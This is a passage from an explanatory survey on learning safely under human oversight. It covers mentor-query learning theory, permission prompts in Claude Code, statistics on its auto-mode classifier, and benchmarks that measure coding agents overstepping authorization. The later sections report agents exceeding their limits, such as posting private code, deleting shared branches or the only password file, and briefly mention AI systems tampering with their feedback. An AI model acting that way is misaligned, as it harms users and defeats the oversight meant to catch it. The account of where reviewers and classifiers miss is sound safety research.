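The features also have to include whatever makes behaviour dangerous. Suppose a van is parked in the middle of a road, and one driver passes it on the left and another on the right. Their average position is the middle of the road, which is also the position of a driver who hits the van. If position were the only feature, the algorithm would certify the crash as safe. The proof excludes such cases by assuming that the rule is linear in the features, but a rule against collisions isn't linear in average position.

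Even when the assumption holds, CoCoRL guarantees only that a policy's expected total cost stays within the limit. A single trip may exceed the limit, so for rare and irreversible harm the guarantee has the same weakness as a tolerated violation rate.

The learner also has to estimate each driver's averages from recordings. One of the paper's theorems gives a number of recordings that is enough if a small excess over the limit is allowed. That number is about 50,000 trips per driver for 10 features, 5 constraints, 200 drivers, a 5% chance of failure, an allowed excess of 0.1 and a setting that gives most weight to roughly the next ten steps.

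In a simulated four-way intersection, CoCoRL stayed safe throughout and earned high rewards once it had about 200 demonstrations. When the certified set was small, CoCoRL occasionally found no usable policy in it, and the car stood still before the intersection. The algorithm also stayed safe when it learned from left and right turns and then had to drive straight on, and when aggressive drivers replaced the cautious ones around it. Methods that tried to infer the drivers' rewards usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars. All the demonstrations came from a program that followed the rule, so the experiment did not test learning from recordings of people who sometimes break it.

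A learner can get beyond the convex hull if it knows the demonstrators were trying to be efficient. If someone taking the shortest permitted route makes a detour, something must block the direct way. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) uses this to choose which demonstrations to request. Its algorithm fits a Gaussian process to the places where earlier routes ran along the edge of a forbidden region. It then picks a start and a goal for which the next route should touch the edge where the model is most uncertain. In simulations and on a robot arm with seven joints, this located forbidden regions more accurately than choosing the start and goal at random. The method needs no examples of forbidden behaviour, but it assumes that every route is close to the best available. If a demonstrator takes a shortcut through a forbidden area, the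 learner will treat that area as permitted.

### Consequences nobody sees and cases nobody asks about

A person can label behaviour correctly only if its consequences are clear to them. When an assistant asks "May I cancel the subscription nobody uses?", the overseer has to remember that the subscription also covers the backups. A clip or simulation can show what would happen next, so the world model makes some of the predictions the person would otherwise have to make. But the clips in the apple experiment were only 50 steps long, less than a second of play, so they could not show any harm that appeared later.

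Some dangers also give no visible warning. Rahtz and colleagues describe a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, which looks fine until the grip opens. They also warn that future AI systems may find ways to tamper with their own feedback that people cannot recognize. Reddy and colleagues expect people to have similar difficulty judging long, complicated tasks such as running a public transport system. They suggest having AI systems help, though the answers would then depend on those systems as well.

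Even a person who answers every question correctly can only help with the cases they are asked about. If one situation in 1,000 contains a particular hazard, 700 randomly chosen clips have about an even chance of missing it. ReQueST improves on random choice by looking for uncertain, unusual and low-reward behaviour. But the four networks learn from the same labels, so they may all make the same mistake with high confidence, and the world model may never produce a hazard absent from its recordings. The agent also stops asking questions after deployment. If it then meets a hazard that no question covered, it acts on the average prediction of the four networks.

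## Asking a mentor: how many questions are needed to avoid an irreversible mistake

A learner that can still ask questions while it works can get help when it meets a hazard. But an overseer who had to answer a question at every step might as well do the job alone. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, work out when a learner can ask less and less often and still avoid an irreparable mistake, which they call a catastrophe.

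### Multiplying the chances of survival

In each round the learner sees a situation and either chooses an action itself or asks a *mentor*, an overseer who names the action they would take there. If the learner asks, it takes the action the mentor names. It can ask only about the situation it is in, so it can't search for a spending limit by asking about purchases at prices it chooses.

An action's payoff is the probability that it does not cause a catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The product of all the payoffs is therefore the probability of finishing the run without a catastrophe. The learner never sees a payoff, because in practice people observe only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. The learner gets all its information from the mentor's answers.

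*Regret* is the mentor's chance of getting through the run without a catastrophe minus the learner's. Suppose that over 10,000 rounds, each of the mentor's actions has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and each of the learner's a 1 in 10,000 chance. The mentor then has a 90.5% chance of getting through and the learner 36.8%, so the regret is about 0.54. The average difference in risk per round is only 0.00009. Most online learning theorems require only that such an average shrink to zero, but Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to shrink to zero as the number of rounds T grows.

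The learner knows T in advance and is more careful when the run is longer. The excess risk is therefore smaller for longer runs, but this risk can still build up from round to round within a single run.

### Why occasional questions are not enough in general

The learner needs some way to apply an answer to situations it has not asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x and μ is the payoff, then

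|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

In other words, using the mentor's answer from a similar situation x′ costs at most L times the distance between the two situations.

Their first theorem shows that, even with this assumption, the learner's worst-case regret approaches 1 if the share of rounds in which it asks falls to zero. In that worst case, the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor could have avoided with certainty.

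The proof uses situations drawn at random from the line between 0 and 1, with two possible actions. The line is divided into f equal sections, and a coin flip for each decides which action is right there. The right action is safe throughout the section, while the wrong one is safe only at the edges and most dangerous in the middle, where it causes a catastrophe with probability L/(2f), the most that local generalization allows. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the right action can change from one section to the next, and the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about the others.

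If L is 1 and the learner may ask 1,000 questions in a million rounds, the proof uses about 31,600 sections. The learner never asks a question in at least 97% of them, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. Each wrong action has at most a 1 in 63,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the average is 1 in 126,000. But the learner takes about 484,000 wrong actions, so it has about a 2% chance of finishing the run without a catastrophe.

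The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With fewer sections than questions, the learner could ask once in each section. With a million sections, the wrong actions would be so mild that even a learner that was always wrong would have at least a 61% chance of surviving.

This is a version of the problem with the strict and the lenient overseer. The learner can now ask which overseer it has, but it would have to ask again in almost every section.

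### Mentors with simple rules

The coin flips create a mentor whose answers follow no pattern. The positive theorem assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the learner knows in advance and that is not too rich.

One measure of richness is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. Suppose colleagues send the spending assistant requests, and it either places the order or declines. If the mentor orders everything up to some limit, a request for 50 dollars can get either answer, depending on the limit. But no limit makes the mentor decline a 50-dollar request and order a 100-dollar one, so this class has VC dimension 1. The class of mentors who decline one band of prices and order everything else has VC dimension 2. In the coin-flip construction, the dimension equals the number of sections and grows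 without bound.

A finite VC dimension is enough if no small group of situations is far more likely than under a uniform draw. If an adversary may choose every situation, the theorem requires a finite *Littlestone dimension*, the number of wrong predictions the adversary can force on the best possible predictor. This dimension is 7 for a spending limit with whole-dollar prices from 0 to 200. It is infinite if prices can take any value, because the adversary can always present a price between the highest one ordered and the lowest one declined.

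The algorithm keeps a weighted list of candidate policies. In each round it draws one according to the weights, and that policy proposes an action. With a small probability it asks the mentor in any case, and lowers the weight of every candidate that disagrees with the answer. It also looks for the nearest earlier situation in which the mentor, when asked, chose the proposed action. If that situation is close enough, the algorithm may take the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor and stores the answer.

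The random questions limit how many mistakes the learner makes, and the distance test limits how much risk each one adds. Over a million rounds of requests that differ only in price, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem's settings have the learner ask at random in one round out of ten, or 100,000 times, and up to 10,000 more times because a price is unfamiliar. It makes up to about 100 mistakes. Each adds at most L/10,000 to the risk, where L is the most the risk can change across the whole price range, so the total excess risk is at most about L/100. This requires the learner to use an answer only for prices within a ten-thousandth of the range, which is 2 cents on a scale from 0 to 200 dollars.

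With n features instead of one, the regret falls like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), again ignoring logarithms. The second exponent is below 1, so the share of rounds with a question still falls to zero.

The algorithm has to go through its whole list of candidates repeatedly, and the list can become very long. For a million rounds and one feature, the construction allows up to 410,000 candidates when the VC dimension is 1 and about 10²⁸ when it is 5.

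Plaut and colleagues also give a simpler algorithm for situations with a single feature and a mentor whose answer changes only a few times as that feature varies. The algorithm divides the feature's range into short intervals, asks the mentor once in each, and halves an interval after using its answer a certain number of times. This works even when an adversary chooses the prices, and the bound has no hidden constants. With one spending limit, L = 1 and a million rounds, one setting of the algorithm needs at most about 158,000 questions, and its chance of catastrophe exceeds the mentor's by at most 0.4 percentage points.

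An assistant that was certain there was only one limit could ask far fewer questions when requests arrive at random prices. It would ask only when a price fell between the highest one it had ordered and the lowest one it had declined. Over a million evenly spread requests, it would ask about 27 questions on average and make no mistakes. The general algorithms ask many more because they do not rely on such a specific assumption, or because they also have to handle an adversary.

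### When an action changes what comes next

In the 2024 model, the learner and the mentor face the same sequence of situations. But a learner that has paid a non-refundable deposit faces different choices the next day from a mentor who hasn't. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to cases like this, where the learner's actions change the situations it faces later.

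They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two actions. One leads to "Heaven", where reward is high forever, and the other to "Hell", where it is low forever. A learner in Hell does as well as anyone could from there, so a comparison that starts from the learner's state would count the learner as successful. The 2025 paper instead runs the learner and the mentor separately from the same starting state and compares their total rewards. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the learner to Hell, the learner's regret is T − 1, almost the largest possible.

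Under conditions like those of the earlier theorem, the regret and the number of questions both grow at most like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithms. The average regret per round therefore falls to zero as T grows. The total regret may still grow, so the bound does not rule out entering a trap near the end of the run. Entering one early would add almost T to the regret, so the probability of doing so must shrink as T grows.

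SafeMDP had to know where each action led and be able to return. This learner needs neither, but its similarity assumption must also cover the consequences of actions. If the learner uses an answer the mentor gave for a state at distance s, the probability of ending up in any given group of states is assumed to change by at most L · s.

The proof first shows that a learner needs only occasional answers, not one every round, and then adds the distance test. The last step does not change the algorithm. The learner never sees payoffs, so its behaviour cannot depend on them, and the safety guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies the similarity assumption. Some of those functions describe the chance of reaching particular states. The learner is therefore about as likely as the mentor to reach any group of states, and its total loss of reward is at most T + 1 times the bound on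 its excess risk.

The new analysis also changes the rates. The table shows how many times longer a run must be for each bound to fall to a tenth of its value, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Number of features | Excess risk, 2024 | Share of rounds with a question, 2024 | Either of the two, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10 billion | 1 million |
| 10 | 10²¹ | 10⁴² | 10²² |

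The 2025 version lets risk fall slightly more slowly so that questioning falls much faster. With ten features, neither bound is useful in practice, and describing an email or a medical case takes more than ten. These are worst-case bounds, and real mentors may be easier to learn from. Still, Plaut and colleagues write that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest starting from recorded decisions so that the learner doesn't have to cover the whole space with questions.

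### Advisors who avoid traps, and learners that expect the worst

Two earlier designs start from a list of possible worlds instead of a measure of distance, and use the evidence to work out which worlds are still plausible.

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), the learner can delegate individual actions to an advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap, a state that permanently lowers what the learner can achieve, and must choose the best long-term action with at least some small probability. An advisor who meets these conditions can still be quite bad at the task. If every action is safe, for example, an advisor who chooses at random meets both.

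The learner begins with N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's habits. At regular intervals it draws one hypothesis according to its current probabilities and adopts the best policy under it. Before taking an action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If so, the action cannot lead into a trap, and the learner takes it. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor. In these cases the hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so watching the advisor gives the learner evidence about which hypothesis is right. Because the learner has only a limited amount to find out, it delegates only a limited number of times.

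Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, not the advisor's. If H is the number of rounds the learner effectively plans for, the regret per round falls like H^(−1/4) and the number of delegations grows like H^(1/4), so planning 16 times further ahead only doubles the delegations. Delegations grow much more slowly than in either paper by Plaut and colleagues, but the regret bound also contains the sixth power of N under a fourth root. With ten hypotheses, two actions and an advisor who picks the best action a tenth of the time, the bound rules out no level of regret until H exceeds about 28 million, even if an unspecified constant in it is as low as 1.

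The learner also takes a risk by discarding hypotheses that have become very unlikely. If it kept them all, a single far-fetched one could make it delegate to the mentor forever. But it will occasionally discard the true hypothesis, and it may then make an irreversible mistake.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow infinitely many possible worlds and make the learner pessimistic. It keeps its most probable world models, adding them in order until they cover a fraction β of its belief, for example 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of these models. To decide whether to ask, it draws one model of the world and one of the mentor, and defers if the mentor's expected reward in that world exceeds the chosen policy's worst-case expected reward by more than a random margin. It also defers if every policy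 has a worst-case expected reward of zero.

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E, one possible model matches the real world exactly until E occurs and gives no reward afterward. Until then, this model and the true one predict the same observations, so no evidence can distinguish them. A sufficiently pessimistic learner therefore continues to allow for this model, which represents a strict overseer, and avoids causing E.

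The designers do not have to describe E or even be able to recognize it. If w is the probability that the learner initially gives to the harsh model, it never causes E for the first time with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/w

If w is one in 100,000, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 99.99999%. Nobody can calculate w for a disaster nobody has thought of, so designers cannot know which β is high enough. The theorem also protects only against first occurrences. Once the mentor has sent a patient's file to an outside address, "sending a file to an outside address" is no longer unprecedented, and the learner may do it in a case where it does more harm.

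Cohen and Hutter prove that the learner eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking falls to zero. The learner can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions and one gives twice the reward, the learner comes to choose the better one more than half the time. But the performance guarantee starts from whatever history the learner has reached, so it would hold even if the learner were already in an inescapable trap. Only the safety theorem deals with traps. Neither performance result bounds how long the learner will take. The true world must be among the learner's models, and for a rich set of models, no computer can do the calculations.

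### Which situations count as similar

Local generalization plays the same role here as the kernel and the Lipschitz constant did for SafeOpt. It excludes mentors whose answers in familiar situations don't help predict their answer in the next situation. Plaut and colleagues prove that if payoffs have Lipschitz constant L and the mentor always chooses the safest action, local generalization holds with constant 2L.

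Their algorithm does not use L, so a wrong guess about L cannot affect its choices. This is an advantage over SafeOpt and LoSBO. But the bound on the algorithm's excess risk is proportional to L, so an overseer who wants to know how safe the learner is still has to supply a value for L.

If the risk jumps at the spending limit, no finite L exists, just as there was no finite Lipschitz constant for yes-or-no verdicts. The theorem allowed about 100 mistakes in the million-round example because each was nearly harmless, but with a sharp limit a single mistake could do irreversible harm. Plaut and colleagues prove that the problem is unsolvable without local generalization, even when the mentor's policy comes from a simple class and the situations are drawn at random.

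The 2025 paper discusses a spot on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, size in millimetres would be a misleading description. Plaut and colleagues point out that a better description would place the two spots far apart, but writing one requires knowing about the jump, just as designing a kernel for deletion requests required knowing that backups matter.

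They add that the learner doesn't need the full description, only a reliable way to tell how far the current situation is from earlier ones. They compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. As with length scales, the learner only loses time if it underestimates similarity, but overestimating it can be dangerous.

### A mentor who is always there and almost always right

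All these results measure the learner against a person, so the guarantees are only as good as that person's judgement. If one in 10,000 of the mentor's decisions is fatal, a learner with no regret still has only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists. Kosoy's condition is stricter, because the proof fails if the advisor may enter a trap under even one hypothesis.

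The models by Plaut and colleagues also assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy, so the same situation always gets the same answer. Suppose a tired mentor approves a 150-dollar order that they would normally decline. The order adds nothing to the learner's regret, because the mentor chose it. But the learner stores the answer and may later apply it to similar requests that a rested mentor would decline.

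The mentor also needs time to answer. At ten seconds each, the 110,000 questions in the million-round example would take about 300 hours. The models also assume that the answer arrives before the situation changes, but a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres for every second its driver takes to look up.

If nobody answers, the learner needs a safe default. Liaw and Plaut study a learner that can abstain. It experiments only where it can guarantee that an error would not be catastrophic, which in practice means close to situations it already knows. Its average loss falls to zero if the situations all come from one fixed distribution. An assistant can usually abstain safely by not placing an order, but a car in moving traffic or a surgical robot halfway through an incision may have no harmless way to abstain.

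Cohen and Hutter also point out that a mentor who supervises instead of acting may fail to recognize that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never have taken those actions alone. This is why the mentor chooses the action in the designs above. With a permission prompt, the agent proposes the action instead, and a person who may already have approved many others has to notice what is wrong with it.

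## Permission prompts in a coding agent: how reliable human answers are

Anthropic's Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs software on a programmer's computer. In Manual mode, it stops and asks the programmer before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The programmer's yes or no labels an action before it happens, so each permission prompt is a query by asking.

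ReQueST chose its questions in order to learn, and a wrong label did no immediate harm. A coding agent asks permission for its next action and proceeds as soon as the person approves, so if the person wrongly approves a forbidden action, the agent carries it out immediately.

The agents, classifiers and benchmarks discussed here show how often people answer wrongly, though none uses a Gaussian process or has a safety theorem like SafeOpt's. The theorems only make assumptions about these errors, for example that they average zero or that a mentor is almost always right.

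### One dangerous command among routine ones

In August 2026, Anthropic made *auto mode* the default for Claude Code's individual and team subscribers. In this mode, an automated classifier reviews actions instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change partly with a study of 1,053 paid testers.

The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

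The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only the tester refused and how often only the classifier blocked the command, which is enough to calculate how often both stopped it and how often neither did.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
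| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The programmer Simon Willison points out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the commands through. Adding a human check would have helped very little, because testers were less likely to object when the classifier had missed something. They refused about 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it allowed.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on: about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Habit would explain the drop, but Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous commands appeared. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start.

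Anthropic makes the product and published these figures to justify changing it. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no files to lose and may have assumed the test environment would contain any damage. But knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful than usual, and real mistakes are often harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command. The catch rate in everyday work could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%. Sampling error is a smaller concern, at about two percentage points either way.

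### Prompts that people don't read, or can't judge

Other studies also find that people pay little attention to prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them.

Reading carefully may not be enough either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt gave the user too little information. Such prompts show a command but not what it will do to the files. A command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves everything in the script. The overseer who approved the 115-dollar printer had the same problem, because the description left out the delivery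 cost.

People can do much better than the paid testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved or refused each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and 35 wrote standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

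Standing rules stopped about 40% of unrequested actions (the assistant carried out 148 of 245). Yan reports that participants who judged every action stopped 20 percentage points more, which comes to about 60%. Human reviewers' catch rates therefore vary widely, since the testers caught only 13.6%. But the participants read descriptions of everyday actions instead of code, more than a third of the actions were unrequested, and the day ended after 18 actions.

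Participants with standing rules saw fewer prompts (11 on average instead of 18) but let more unrequested actions through. Participants explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. They had set 114 of the 140 standing rules to "ask", which postponed most decisions until the assistant was waiting for an answer. The three designs differed in several respects, so the experiment doesn't show which difference was responsible.

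### 97% of prompts, but only 61% of plans

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use. In March, its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) had put the figure at 93%. These figures don't measure how often people answer wrongly, because a perfectly careful programmer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the proposed actions were safe and wanted.

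When the agent instead presents a plan for a whole task, people reject 39% of the plans, so they evidently don't approve everything an agent shows them. However, a programmer may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39% does not show that people are better at spotting danger in plans than in commands. To find out, someone would have to plant a dangerous step in a plan, as the vendor did with commands.

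The 97% also excludes everything users have told the agent not to ask about. By June 2026, about half of the users of the command-line version had created rules that automatically allow certain commands, and nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. A learner that treated silence as approval would therefore count actions that users were never asked about as approved.

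Silence can also mean different things for different users. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them probably supervise by watching the work instead of answering prompts. A learner that recorded only the answers would miss objections made by interrupting.

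### What a learner can conclude from an approval

Suppose that 1 in 100 proposed actions is dangerous, and that people approve 97% of the safe ones and, like the testers, 86.4% of the dangerous ones. Of 10,000 proposals, they approve 9,603 safe actions and about 86 dangerous ones. Approval therefore lowers the chance that an action is dangerous only slightly, from 1% to about 0.9% (86/9,689).

After 50 prompts, people catch only about 5% of dangerous commands, so an approval lowers the chance that a command is dangerous only from 1% to 0.98%. Even at the better catch rate, lowering that chance from 1% to 0.1% would take about 20 independent approvals, and only 54% of safe commands would receive 20 in a row.

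A refusal is more informative than an approval, but it raises the chance that an action is dangerous only from 1% to about 4%, because safe actions are so common that most refusals concern them. People may also refuse for reasons other than danger. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They recommend that permission systems distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. A programmer who refuses to let the agent delete a folder may want it to keep the folder, or to make a backup first. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may come from fatigue.

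Asking several people and following the majority makes things worse. If five people answer independently and each catches 13.6% of dangerous actions, the chance that at least three refuse is

10 × 0.136³ × 0.864² + 5 × 0.136⁴ × 0.864 + 0.136⁵ ≈ 2%.

A majority vote improves accuracy only when each voter is right more than half the time. Here, most people approve both safe and dangerous actions, so a majority vote makes approval even more likely.

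| Rule for blocking an action | Dangerous actions blocked | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One person refuses | 13.6% | 3% |
| At least 3 of 5 refuse | 2% | 0.03% |
| At least 1 of 5 refuses | 52% | 14% |
| At least 1 of 21 refuses | 95% | 47% |

Blocking an action if any one person refuses it works better, but catching 95% of dangerous actions this way takes 21 people and blocks nearly half of the safe ones. These figures also assume that people make errors independently, which is unlikely when everyone reads the same uninformative prompt.

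The errors in these answers do not average zero, which is a problem for a learner like SafeOpt. If it records a yes as 1 and a no as −1, the average answer about a dangerous command approaches 0.73, far above a threshold of 0, and more answers make the learner more confident that the command is safe. The search for the spending limit would usually fail too, because an overseer who caught forbidden purchases at the testers' rate would have an 86% chance of wrongly approving the 150-dollar one.

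A learner given both refusal rates could correct for them, because people would refuse a dangerous command 13.6% of the time and a safe one only 3%. Telling these rates apart with a 5% chance of each kind of error takes more than 60 independent answers about the same command. The learner would also need the rates for its own overseers. An organization could measure them as the vendor did, by occasionally showing staff a dangerous command that the system will not run.

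### How the classifier judges consent

In the version of auto mode that Anthropic described in March 2026, a language model acting as a classifier checked Claude Code's riskier actions, such as most shell commands and changes outside the project. Claude Code could read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because version control keeps earlier copies and makes such edits easy to review. The classifier's input included the user's messages and the agent's actions but left out the agent's explanations, so that they could not lead it to a bad decision.

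The classifier first checks whether an action matches a rule, such as one against destroying data or sending it outside the organization. It then looks for exceptions and for evidence that the user authorized this particular action. Under its instructions, anything the agent decides on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise, even if it would help with the task.

For example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete a group of them. The classifier should block the deletion because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name. The classifier should block that too, because the user never identified that job and it could be someone else's.

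It decides in two stages. A quick first pass, which errs on the side of blocking, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the real cases in which an agent had gone too far. A slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one stopped. Together they blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, measured on 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' work, but missed 17% of the real cases in which an agent had gone too far.

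That 17% comes from 52 actions, so sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it would leave out any cases too subtle for anyone to notice. The miss rate in the August study was 11%, but that study used clearly dangerous commands invented for the purpose, so the lower rate does not show that the classifier had improved.

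If we again assume that 1 in 100 proposed actions is dangerous, then at the March error rates an action that the classifier allows has about a 0.17% chance of being dangerous, compared with 0.9% for one that a person approves. The classifier's approval is therefore much stronger evidence that an action is safe, but one or two of every thousand actions it allows would still be dangerous.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but overestimated what the user had consented to. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed set of changes, and the classifier counted this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In others, it counted approval of an earlier, similar action as permission for the new one.

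A Gaussian process with too long a length scale makes much the same mistake, but the classifier has no length scale to shorten. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no version that fixed the problem without doing more harm than good. A stricter reading of consent would also block more of the actions users want.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the person. At the error rates above, about two-thirds of the blocked actions would be dangerous, instead of 1 in 100. People might take prompts about such actions more seriously, although Yan's participants approved many unrequested actions even when these were common. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for important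 changes to live systems.

### Agents that consult the user

Human errors would matter less if agents rarely tried to exceed their authority. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 286 tasks, called AuthorizationBench, to measure how often agents do this. They built the tasks from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. Each task has an instruction, a test of whether the agent completed it, and a list of actions the user did not authorize. In one, the user asks the agent to find the cause of a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent finds the cause but also posts sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

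Zhang, Li and colleagues ran every task with four language models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, for 6,864 runs in total. The agents went beyond their authorization in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall. Because every task is based on a case where an agent had already overstepped, 19.2% is not an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

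Each agent tended to commit violations on the same tasks. In a smaller test, the researchers gave each agent the same task three times. If every run had an independent 19.2% chance of a violation, about 47% of these sets of three would contain at least one, but only 24.3% did. A user who gave an agent one of the tasks on which it tended to overstep would therefore face a much higher risk than the average, as with the functions on which SafeOpt kept failing.

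The agent overstepped in 14.0% of the 2,182 runs in which it contacted the user before finishing the task, and in 21.6% of the other runs. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, agent program, reasoning effort and subject area.

This is a correlation, and asking may not be what kept the agents within their authority. More cautious agents may both ask more and overstep less, and the need to ask may be more obvious in some tasks than in others. Also, in at least 207 of the 306 runs that make up the 14.0%, the agent first asked a question only after overstepping. Asking could not have prevented that first violation, so the 14.0% is not the failure rate of agents that ask first.

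The user in these tests was also a language model following a script. It replied whenever the agent contacted it and was instructed to refuse every action on the unauthorized list. It did not tire or approve prompts without reading them. Zhang, Li and colleagues write that studies with real users are needed before concluding that asking makes agents overstep less. If real users caught only 13.6% of dangerous requests, an agent that asked before every dangerous action would still get permission for most.

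### Stating the limits in advance

An overseer can also state the limits before the agent starts. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving Claude Code two versions of 76 harmless tasks, with the same files and scoring rules. Only one version included a paragraph saying what the user authorized. In one task, the agent had to tidy a folder that included a file with the only copy of some passwords for a live system. An agent that deleted this file completed the task but counted as overeager.

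| Model running in Claude Code | Overeager runs, limits stated | Overeager runs, limits removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Because the two versions differed only in that paragraph, this result is much better evidence of causation than the AuthorizationBench comparison. But the researchers had chosen the 76 tasks by hand. In a larger set of 500 tasks that also varied the wording, the files and other details, the gap between stating explicit limits and stating none was only 2.6 to 3.1 percentage points, too small to be statistically significant. Stating the limits can prevent violations, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the tasks.

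The same study found large differences between agent programs. With the models that all the programs shared, OpenHands was overeager in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Qu, Zhang and colleagues attributed the lower rate to OpenHands asking before it continues. But they had switched off confirmation prompts in the tests, so the runs could not show what happens when a person answers them.

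*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, reversed the ranking. OpenHands was overeager in 36% of runs on average, the most of the four programs. The rate across all 10,000 runs was 19.5%, but the method steered towards tasks that had already caused trouble, so this rate too is a poor guide to everyday use. *SNARE* also counted any file that an agent added or removed without being asked, which the earlier study did not, and some of the models had changed.

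With so many differences, neither study shows whether asking for permission makes an agent safer. A direct test would give the same agent the same tasks with permission prompts switched on or off at random, and have real people answer the prompts at both the start and the end of a long session.
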